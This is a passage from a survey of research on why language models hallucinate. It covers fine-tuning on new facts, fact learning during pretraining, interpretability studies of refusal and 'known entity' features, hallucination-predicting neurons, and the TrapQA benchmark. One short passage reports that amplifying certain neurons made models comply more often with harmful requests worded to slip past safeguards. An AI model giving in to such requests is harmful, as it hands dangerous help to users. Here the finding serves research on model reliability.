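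A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still retain a trace of the old fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements. Facts that the model could no longer give in answer to any test question still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when it learned them. In a sample of 54 failures, about 69% of the answers gave the most recently taught fact instead.

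### A dispute about attention

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that accuracy depends on how new facts are distributed across types, as well as on their number. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes. When every question about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model already knew. Even a small number of unknown facts severely reduced accuracy if the training data contained no familiar facts of the same type. When some familiar facts remained, accuracy fell slowly at first. Rehearsing old facts may therefore protect the model, and adding known facts at the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy.

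Unlike Zucchet and colleagues, they found that training on new facts weakened the model's attention to people's names. When they added a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers, the model made fewer errors about the affected attribute and about real-world facts. Changes in attention therefore probably contribute to these errors, although the penalty restricts much more than attention to names.

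Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest how both findings could be right. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, accuracy on old facts fell to 78%, the same as with full training. When they trained only the attention layers, accuracy stayed at 93%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Changes to the feed-forward layers are enough to cause the damage. They also change what later attention layers receive, which could weaken attention to names even if the attention layers' parameters stay fixed. The models also differed, since Zucchet and colleagues trained theirs only on biographies.

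Dang and colleagues also found that damage spreads mainly between similarly worded tasks. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19% on tasks with similar wording, depending on whether the meaning was also the same, but by only 6 to 7% on tasks with different wording. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise overlap in meaning, but a name like Bergadena resembles real city names in both spelling and meaning, so their experiment doesn't show which kind of resemblance matters.

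### Following facts through pretraining

Researchers can also track how a model learns facts during pretraining if its developers publish its checkpoints and training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared six checkpoints of one such model, OLMo. The model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training text, and this was already true early in training. Frequent facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

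How often a fact appears in training is also far from a complete predictor of whether a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models gained and lost between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. The models learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times in an interval and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. The finished model could therefore get a fact wrong that an earlier checkpoint got right.

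*Hubble* (2025) trained a set of models for studying memorisation, controlling how many times and at what stages certain passages appeared in the pretraining text. Memorisation of passages inserted 256 times rose as the copies appeared and declined once they stopped. Models that saw the passages late in training remembered them better at the end than models that saw them early. This shows that timing affects memory for text, but it doesn't measure how often a model invents an answer when the memory fades.

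Looking only at the finished model can hide such forgetting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted documents once each at known points in the training of an OLMo 2 model. At the end of training, early documents had left about as strong a trace as late ones, as if the model had forgotten nothing. But the late documents' traces, which had less time to fade, were weaker to begin with because the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, was low by then. Following each document through 69 checkpoints showed that most of the trace had disappeared.

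The usual measure of training progress, how well a model predicts text, can also hide forgetting. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents for 100 passes. Its prediction of the text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Developers rarely repeat documents that often, so the collapse may not occur in ordinary pretraining.

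### Errors that a model learns from itself

In the experiments described above, researchers supplied the facts, whether true or invented. A model can also learn false statements that it produces itself during reinforcement learning, if the reward depends only on the final answer. For example, it might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and earn full reward for the right answer. Training then makes the whole response more likely, including the false sentence.

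Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked such statements across eight checkpoints of six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one option, and measured how often the model chose it before and after the training step. The rate rose by 4.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.2 points for false statements about questions that the models did not train on. It rose almost as much for statements that the model had retracted in its reasoning as for the others.

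The untrained questions rule out a general drift towards false answers. But they don't separate the effect of rewarding the false sentence from that of other training on the same question. The choices offered may also have been false alternatives, in which case a model that picks its earlier claim wouldn't necessarily state it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this limit, but they also found that the false statements became more probable as text after the original question, which is closer to ordinary use.

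### From small models to deployed ones

Some of these results now extend well beyond small models, while others don't:

| Result | Where researchers have tested it | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Facts follow a plateau in which lookup circuits form | Models of 44 to 400 million parameters, trained only on biographies | Large models learn facts from mixed text in the same way |
| Confidence about unseen people arises with knowledge | Small models from the same experiments | The effect persists in large models after post-training |
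| Learning new facts by fine-tuning damages old ones | PaLM 2-S and open models of up to 32 billion parameters | Developers' own fine-tuning contains enough new facts to matter |
| Reinforcement learning reinforces a model's own false statements | Open models of up to 30 billion parameters | This noticeably raises errors in ordinary answers |

The third result has the broadest support, but the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Gekhman and colleagues found little harm from unknown facts when they stopped training at the best point. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on familiar facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier version's probabilities prevented most of the decline and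 left accuracy above its starting level.

According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on new facts may therefore explain few of the errors in models trained this way.

The training text of the leading commercial models is secret, so outsiders can study only indirectly how often it mentions something. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used citation counts as a substitute and found that models invented fewer authors for highly cited papers, across models and academic fields. Papers with more citations also tended to have more Google results, and their titles tended to appear more often in a large searchable text collection. The pattern fits the training experiments, but widely cited papers differ from obscure ones in other ways besides how often they appear in the training text.

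In a closer test, researchers would insert invented people into the pretraining text of a large open model at several frequencies, then put copies of the model through different kinds of post-training. They could then ask each copy about these people and about others it had never seen. The answers would show whether a model of that size also becomes confident about people it has never seen, and whether training it to abstain removes that confidence.

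## Inside the model: circuits, neurons and the moment an answer is fixed

Training experiments can show that a change in the data makes a model err more often, but they don't show what happens inside the model while it writes a particular wrong answer. To find out, researchers record a trained model's internal activity as it answers, then change part of that activity and see whether the answer changes. They have learned a good deal about why models answer when they should abstain, but much less about why a model gives one false answer instead of another.

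### Reading and changing internal activity

For each token, a language model keeps a list of typically a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Each layer reads the list and adds to its values, and the final version determines the probabilities for the next token. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Feed-forward layers contain neurons, each of which adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the list, scaled by an activation that depends on the text.

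Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore often train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the hidden state x as a sum of patterns with clearer meanings:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a fixed pattern, each a measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. There are more patterns than numbers in the hidden state, but training keeps most of the a's at zero for any one token. Researchers call such a pattern a feature and name it after the texts in which it is active. The name is an interpretation, so a feature labelled "basketball player" might also be active on other athletes.

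Besides copying activity from one run into another (activation patching), researchers have two main ways of changing it:

- **Steering** adds a multiple of a feature's pattern to the hidden state, so that x becomes x + αd.
- **Scaling** multiplies a neuron's activation, for example by 0 to switch it off or by 2 to double it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model could avoid many errors if it could distinguish names it has facts about from names it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that make this distinction in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

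They had the models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and on unknown names.

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

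Next, they steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every time, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. When they altered the model's parameters so that no layer could write the "unknown" pattern, refusals fell sharply. The larger Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

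Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse. So post-training probably linked refusal to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

They also found that the "unknown" feature weakens the attention that normally fetches facts about a name. If the feature activated by mistake, the model could fail to recall something it had learned. But the feature responds to names, and a model may have learned a player's team without learning his birthday.

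### Refusal as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how such features lead to an answer or a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. But when it receives only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the chat format, it continues with "Pickleball". The model still tends to guess after post-training, but something in the chat setting suppresses that tendency.

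To find out what, the researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million features do the work of Claude's feed-forward neurons. For a single prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features activate or suppress which others. They compared Batkin with the basketball player Michael Jordan:

1. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, which are also active in other texts where the model questions a premise or lacks information. Refusal is therefore the default.
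2. The name Michael Batkin activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Other features, related to sport, favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them and the model apologises.
4. With Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

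The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing feature activity in Claude itself. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude refuse, which did not fit the proposed mechanism. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

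### The paper that Karpathy didn't write

On this account, a model hallucinates when something suppresses its default refusal even though it lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked for an error that occurred without their interfering with the model. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

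None of the "known answer" features were active in the Batson prompt. Several were active in the Karpathy prompt, though less than in the Jordan prompt. When the researchers substantially weakened these features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and Claude eventually refused to answer. Claude seems to have recognised Karpathy's name and answered as if it also had information about his papers.

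Few studies come this close to explaining a single natural error, because the researchers changed the activity behind the answer they wanted to explain. But the change made Claude refuse to answer rather than name a paper that Karpathy did write, so it helps explain why Claude answered at all, but not why it chose that paper. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude connected Karpathy with deep learning and picked a well-known paper on the subject, which is plausible, but they didn't trace that choice.

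The refusal is also less specific than it looks. Weakening the same features made Claude less certain about Michael Jordan, whose sport it could otherwise name. Weakening them enough might stop any answer, true or false. A better test would use many authors and measure how much weakening it takes before Claude refuses. If false attributions took much less weakening to stop than true ones, the strength of these features would partly reflect what the model has learned.

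The same mechanism could be part of why the model gives the wrong birthday for the hypothetical chemist Ilse Varga. If the model recognises the surname because of a famous violinist, its "known answer" features might become active and suppress the refusal. This would not explain why it then writes 17 September.

### How much the tracing covers

The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they write that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Most of their examples are about other things, such as rhyming and medical diagnosis, so the figure does not measure the share of hallucinations the method can explain.

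The replacement model copies Claude's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. This matters because the "unknown" feature in Gemma interfered with recall in attention.

Some of the checks also can't fail, because the researchers hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer when they change a feature, so direct effects before that layer always match the graph. Changes in the model's answer are better evidence, and Lindsey and colleagues regard them as the most important check.

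*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) provides further evidence that refusal is a separate process. It used a sparse autoencoder to compare refusals with wrong answers and found seven features associated with refusing, such as an apologetic tone and polite phrasing, but none that marked an invented answer. This fits the idea that refusal is the default, because a model could then invent an answer when refusal failed, without needing a separate signal to do so. However, an autoencoder can miss features, so not finding one is weak evidence.

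Only one of the seven features produced the opening word of the refusal, and the causal effect came from that word. A different feature, associated with hedging, best distinguished refusals from wrong answers but did not produce the refusals.

### Neurons that predict errors

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons whose activity predicts false answers on any subject. They selected them as follows:

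1. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA ten times. They kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without refusing.
2. GPT-4o marked the words in each response that contained the answer, leaving out phrases such as "The answer is".
3. For each neuron, they divided the size of what it added at those words by the size of the layer's total output.
4. They trained a classifier to predict from these values whether the answer was false. A penalty on the classifier's weights set most of them to zero, and the neurons left with positive weights became the "H-Neurons".

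These neurons made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons in the six models tested. Gemma 3 4B has about 35 of them among its 348,160 feed-forward neurons (calculated here).

The researchers then tested the classifiers on single responses to other questions. The table shows the percentage of answers classified correctly and, in brackets, the result for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

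| Model | General trivia | Web questions | Biomedicine | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78 (62) | 72 (56) | 76 (59) | 91 (81) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81 (61) | 71 (57) | 70 (53) | 87 (57) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77 (62) | 71 (60) | 71 (56) | 72 (57) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84 (65) | 69 (59) | 72 (62) | 96 (58) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 (56) | 63 (53) | 66 (53) | 43 (51) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 (68) | 67 (59) | 74 (67) | 97 (70) |

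The classifiers were trained only on general trivia, so the signal carries over to other kinds of question. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the selected neurons did worse than random ones. Even on trivia, the classifiers misclassified 16% to 30% of answers.

### What happened when the neurons became more active

To test what these neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3 and gave the models four tests:

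- questions with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers;
- questions about a document that contains false information;
- correct answers that the user then disputes;
- harmful requests worded to get past the model's safeguards.

With stronger activations, the models generally accepted more false premises, followed the false documents more often, gave up more correct answers and complied with more harmful requests. The trend was not always steady; Gemma 3 4B, for instance, gave in to users more often at first and then less often as the activations grew stronger.

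The neurons therefore seem to affect how readily a model complies in general. None of the four tests measures how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions, though the false-premise test comes close. In the second test, following the document counts as "over-compliant", whereas on Vectara's leaderboard, keeping to the supplied text is the correct behavior. The same change to the neurons could therefore raise factuality errors while lowering faithfulness errors.

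Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that the neurons are causally linked to over-compliance, but in their discussion they more cautiously describe the link to hallucination itself as a correlation. They also report that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, because reducing hallucinations has to be balanced against keeping the model helpful.

They give two pieces of evidence that the neurons arise in pretraining. First, they applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the corresponding base models and measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random false answer higher than a random correct one. The AUROC was above the chance level of 0.5 for all six base models on three sets of questions, and it exceeded 0.86 for the two Mistral models on trivia.

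They also ranked all neurons by how little their parameters changed in post-training, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least, so randomly chosen neurons would average 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

These results show that the predictive signal exists before post-training. They don't show that the pretraining objective produced it, as Gao and colleagues claim it did, because the study compared finished models and did not change the objective. Post-training could also play a role by changing how other parts of the model respond to the same neurons.

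### Other researchers' tests of the H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. They could again predict errors. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions.

But they found little reason to regard the selected neurons as special. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the method had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the others. Repeating the selection on resampled data yielded partly different neurons, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question.

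Switching the neurons off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, although removing a source of errors should, if anything, raise it. Switching off random neurons from the same layers instead lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the fall was specific to the selected neurons.

This doesn't quite refute the original claim. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so accuracy could have fallen because the model abstained more often, as a less compliant model would. They also used a fixed penalty to select neurons, whereas Gao and colleagues had tuned theirs partly so that switching the neurons off would preserve performance on trivia. Counting false answers and refusals separately would settle whether switching the neurons off prevents any hallucinations.

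In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether the signal carries over between more distant subjects. They trained classifiers for five open models in six areas: general trivia, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 in the area they were trained on and only 0.563 in the others.

They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in a model's neurons. But the areas they compared differ in task as well as subject matter. The finance task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the code task was to spot security flaws. A wrong answer to either is an error of judgement, which few researchers would call a hallucination. The results are therefore compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, whose classifiers trained on one set of factual questions also worked on others.

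### When the first word decides the answer

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) argues that a false answer becomes hard to avoid once the model writes its first token. Finding neurons that predict an error doesn't establish when this happens. Akarlar, the sole author, works at the Chimera Research Initiative, a small independent group in Istanbul, and ran all the experiments on one small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

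The model completed each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the capital, Naypyidaw, three times and with Yangon, the largest city, 17 times. Since the prompt stayed the same, the answers differed only because tokens were chosen at random.

Akarlar then used activation patching to test how easily a correct run could be made false, and a false run correct. At the first generated token, he copied the hidden state at one of the model's 28 layers from a false run into a correct run of the same prompt, or the reverse. For each layer and direction, he ran three trials on each of eight prompts, or 24 in total.

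| | Correct answer became false | False answer became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective layer | 87.5% (21 of 24) | 33.3% (8 of 24) |
| Average of all 28 layers | 68.5% | 16.0% |

Akarlar compares a false answer to a valley that is easy for a ball to roll into but hard to roll out of. Consistent with this comparison, patching four consecutive tokens at layer 20 corrected more answers than patching one.

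But the headline figures come from the best of 28 layers, and picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates an effect. Patching layer 20 spoiled 87.5% of correct answers in the main comparison but only 58% in another part of the study that used the same layer and token. It repaired between 12.5% and 33.3% of wrong answers across the paper's results for that setting. He describes the best-layer results as exploratory and calls for a repeat with at least 100 trials per condition and layers chosen in advance.

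A simpler possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the model seldom completes these prompts correctly, so almost any disturbance could make a correct run go wrong. When the prompts were rerun without patching, only 10.4% of the completions were correct. Patching a correct run with activity from another correct run, and measuring how often it stays correct, could rule this out, but the paper reports controls only for repairing false answers. In those controls, activity from an unrelated prompt repaired 12.5%, and the difference from 33.3% could still be chance (p = 0.056).

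Akarlar used a probe to predict how often a model would answer a prompt falsely, based on the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before it generated the first token. The predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual rates across all prompts, but mostly because the probe had learned to recognise kinds of prompt that the model nearly always got wrong, such as those about something invented. Within the three largest categories of prompt, the correlations were −0.05, −0.20 and 0.45, none of them statistically significant.

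The Myanmar example shows that missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The model sometimes wrote Naypyidaw, which would be hard to guess. As with Kim and colleagues' reworded questions, the fact was in the parameters, but the model gave a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

### CausalGaze and its graph

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGaze*, also describe their method as a causal intervention, but they change something else. Their aim is to detect false answers after a language model has written them. The method works in three steps:

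1. It turns the answer into a graph. Each token's hidden state at one layer is a node, and the attention that one token pays to another is an edge between them. A detector, a separate network trained on answers labelled as true or false, will classify this graph.
2. For each edge, it estimates how much a small change would affect the detector's loss, L. If A is the strength of the attention, the sensitivity is S = |A × ∂L/∂A|.
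3. A small additional network uses A and S to strengthen or weaken each edge, and the detector classifies the revised graph.

The "intervention" therefore takes place inside the detector. It can show that the detector's output depends on a connection between two words, but the method doesn't rerun the language model with that connection changed.

Kong and colleagues tested the method on three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, and on four question sets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93. It beat HaluGNN, an earlier detector from the same group that uses the unrevised graph, in all 12 comparisons. The gain averaged 0.016 (calculated here) and ranged from 0.0002 for Llama 2 on TruthfulQA to 0.048 for Mistral on HaluEval. In eight comparisons, the gain was smaller than the variation the researchers report for their own method.

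They also tested the method with parts removed. Detection usually got worse without the sensitivities, and much worse for Llama 2 on HaluEval. But for Qwen2 on science questions, two versions without them did better than the full method. On Llama 2, removing a step that only shortens the hidden states before classification hurt detection far more than removing the sensitivities did, lowering the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.88 to 0.61.

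The description is unclear about how the method calculates the sensitivities for a new answer. The detector's loss depends on whether the answer is true, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.

Many different graphs could support equally good predictions, so better detection doesn't show that the graph describes how the error arose. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, the method cuts the edge between "ideas" and "drugs" in a false answer, which they take as a sign that the two words were only spuriously connected. To test this interpretation, they could block the attention between these words in the language model and have it answer again. If the new answer didn't mention drugs, and blocking other connections made no difference, the edge would have contributed to the error.

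### Limits of internal interventions as evidence

Even an intervention in the model itself can mislead if it is much stronger than anything that happens naturally. Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma by adding patterns about twice the size of the hidden state. Gao and colleagues suspect that their strongest changes sometimes pushed the models into states unlike any they normally enter. A model in such a state may invent an answer for reasons that don't contribute to its everyday errors.

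Researchers could avoid this by copying natural levels of activity. For example, they could raise Claude's "known answer" features in the Batson prompt only as far as the Karpathy prompt raised them. If Claude then invented a paper, that level of activity would be enough to cause such an error. If it still refused, something else in the Karpathy prompt must have contributed.

Researchers may be able to detect a signal of false answers without being able to use it to prevent them. In preliminary work, Akarlar found a pattern in Qwen's hidden states that distinguished false from correct answers with about 80% accuracy. Removing the pattern while the model wrote did not prevent the false answers, and later layers rebuilt it within two or three tokens. The pattern may have been a by-product of the error, or one of several mechanisms that can produce it.

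Finally, results depend on whether researchers distinguish correct answers from refusals. The features in Gemma and Claude mainly affect whether the model answers. Turning them down could lower the share of wrong answers but also suppress correct ones, much like a stricter instruction to abstain. Patching in Qwen sometimes turned a false answer into a correct one, but only for prompts the model could already complete correctly on another try.

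## Known facts that go unused: competing associations

Akarlar's small model could name the capital of Myanmar but usually gave the wrong city. A fact is missing if no wording of a question elicits it, and unused if the model gives it in response to some prompts but not the one that produced the error. More training text could supply a missing fact, but it wouldn't necessarily help a model use one it already has.

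Rare facts can account for missing knowledge. A common explanation for unused knowledge is that a more frequent association from the training text wins.

### Words that trigger a false answer

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace false answers to groups of words in the prompt. In one example, the open model OLMo-7B completes a text about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model may write "Elton John", who was not born there. The model becomes more likely to make this mistake if the text adds that the singer never watched *The Lion King*. Elton John composed songs for that film, but the added sentence is no reason to choose him.

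Sun and colleagues call such a group of tokens a subsequence. The tokens have to appear in the same order, but other words can stand between them, so "Lion", "King" and "El" form one. They measure the association between a trigger in the prompt and words in the output as

Ψ = log [ P(words in output, given trigger in prompt) / P(words in output) ]

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs and in 20% of outputs for prompts containing the trigger. The ratio is 20, and Ψ is about 3.0. If the trigger makes no difference, Ψ is zero. On this account, a model hallucinates when the associations favouring the false answer add up to more than those favouring the right one.

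If the false association is much stronger, the model is confidently wrong. If both are weak, as with rare facts, the answer is a matter of chance. The account therefore covers missing knowledge too, but it is hard to refute because one can attribute almost any error to a stronger association afterwards. Adding up the associations is also correct only if the subsequences are independent, and "Lion King" and "King" overlap. Sun and colleagues present this part as intuition, not as a proof. They do prove that a transformer, the network design behind current language models, *can* represent subsequences in this way, but not that trained models do.

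### Keeping the trigger and changing everything else

To find the trigger behind a particular false answer, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It makes 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones, such as "born" with "died" or "married".
2. For each token in the original prompt, it measures how much more often the false answer appears when that token is present, and keeps the 20 best tokens.
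3. It extends each of these by one more token from the prompt, measures again, and keeps the 20 best combinations.
4. It repeats the third step until the combinations stop improving or reach a maximum length.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the trigger still produces the false answer when the text around it changes. They kept half of the prompt's tokens and filled the gaps in four ways, from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT. They compared their algorithm with standard attribution methods, which score how much each token in a prompt influences the output. The table shows how often the false answer returned, averaged over seven sets of prompts.

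| Method of choosing the tokens | Llama 70B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' algorithm | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Attention weights | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| LIME | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Gradient SHAP | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| ReAgent | too slow to finish | 23.7% (five sets) |

The comparison favours the new algorithm, because it searches for tokens that work across many prompts, while the other methods explain a single prompt. The table also lacks a baseline that picks half the tokens at random, which would show how often the error returns anyway. That rate could be high for some sets, since even the attention weights brought back more than half of the errors on one set of numerical questions. On OLMo's biographies, the attention weights brought back 0.2% of the errors and the new algorithm brought back 17.3%.

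A small part of a prompt can be enough to trigger an error. Asked to summarise a paper from a link, GPT-4o instead described a very famous paper on the optimisation method Adam. The algorithm identified fragments of the link as the trigger. When Sun and colleagues surrounded similar links with random characters, or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o again named the Adam paper. They note that other well-known papers might also appear.

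This intervention on the prompt shows that a few tokens can be enough to produce a false answer. It doesn't show why the model failed to give the right one, since a model that had never learned where Elvis Crespo was born could also write "Elton John".

OLMo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues searched it for these associations. For each trigger, they counted how many of the documents that contain it also contain the false answer. The higher this share, the more often the trigger brought back the error. The correlation was 0.72, so the share accounts for about half of the variation. Sun and colleagues conclude that "more frequent but non-factual associations outweigh faithful ones". To show this, they would also have to count how often each trigger occurs with the right answer, but they counted only the false answers.

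### Two scientists and one deciding fact

A group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built TrapQA, a July 2026 test described in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists and used software to find pairs with very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people and added one fact that rules out one of them. TrapQA separately checks whether the model being tested knows that fact.

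One question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten. Einstein received the prize, so the answer is Witten.

Four models answered 2,925 such questions without web search, once with only the two names and the description, and once with both scientists' profiles added. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models two yes-or-no questions, called probes, about the deciding fact. In this example, the probes were whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did.

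| Model and setting | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Both probes right | Share of names-only errors made despite two right probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 86% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 79% | 45% |
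| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 97% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 0% | 98% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 86% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 87% | 53% |

With low thinking, for instance, Claude answered both probes correctly on 2,233 questions but still chose the wrong scientist on 424 of them. Gemini's low error rates warrant caution because Gemini wrote the questions.

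The profiles removed nearly all the errors. The models could evidently compare two people and apply a "never" when given the facts, so they had mostly struggled to recall the deciding fact while answering the longer question. Supplying facts doesn't always work so well. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) examined models that received facts as graphs or tables. When the models hallucinated, their feed-forward layers tended not to incorporate the supplied facts, and the models relied instead on what was stored in their parameters.

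Missing knowledge still explains part of the result. With low thinking, Claude's error rate was 19% when it had answered both probes correctly and 40% when it had missed at least one. When models had answered only one probe correctly, they erred more often if they had missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate than if they had missed the fact about the right one. This was true in all eight configurations.

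### What a right answer to a probe proves

A model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck. With low thinking, Claude got exactly one probe right on 667 questions and neither right on 25. If all its wrong probe answers were guesses with even odds, it probably guessed right about as often. About 640 of the 2,233 questions with two right probes would then include at least one guess. If Claude chose the wrong scientist on 40% of those 640, as it did when it got one probe right, they would account for about 256 of its 424 errors on questions with two right probes. The remaining 168 or so, which involved no guessing on the probes, would be 24% of all its errors, compared with 61% for the full 424 (calculated here).

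This correction probably removes too many errors, since a wrong probe answer can also come from a false belief, and false beliefs don't imply that other answers were lucky guesses. For Claude with high thinking, the same calculation would remove more errors than there were. For Gemini with low thinking, it would leave 41 of 57, still more than half of all its errors. Models therefore do seem to make some errors on facts they know, but the published shares probably overstate how common these errors are. Open questions, such as which prizes Witten has won, would be much harder to answer correctly by luck.

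Even when a correct answer to the probe isn't a lucky guess, it shows only that the model can produce the fact when asked for it directly. The probe names both the person and the prize. The longer question names two people, and the model has to check the prize for each of them without being prompted to. So a model can have the fact stored in its parameters and still fail to retrieve it when given the longer question.

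The researchers could narrow this down by asking the two probes before the main question in the same conversation. If the errors disappeared, the model had failed to recall the fact. If they remained, it had recalled the fact but failed to apply it. The results with profiles suggest that most of the errors would disappear.

Competing associations also seem to produce errors that are hard to notice. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's stated confidence averaged 85% for both right and wrong answers. Methods based on Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity or the uncertainty of its answers detected its errors with AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the answer with both scientists' profiles reached 0.99.

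### Walking to the car wash

TrapQA also has 500 questions about everyday choices, in which the prompt contains the information needed to answer. In one, a user is documenting a toll error. The payroll office scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original for a refund. Asked what to submit to payroll, a model chose the original, although a copy would do and the user needs the original for the refund.

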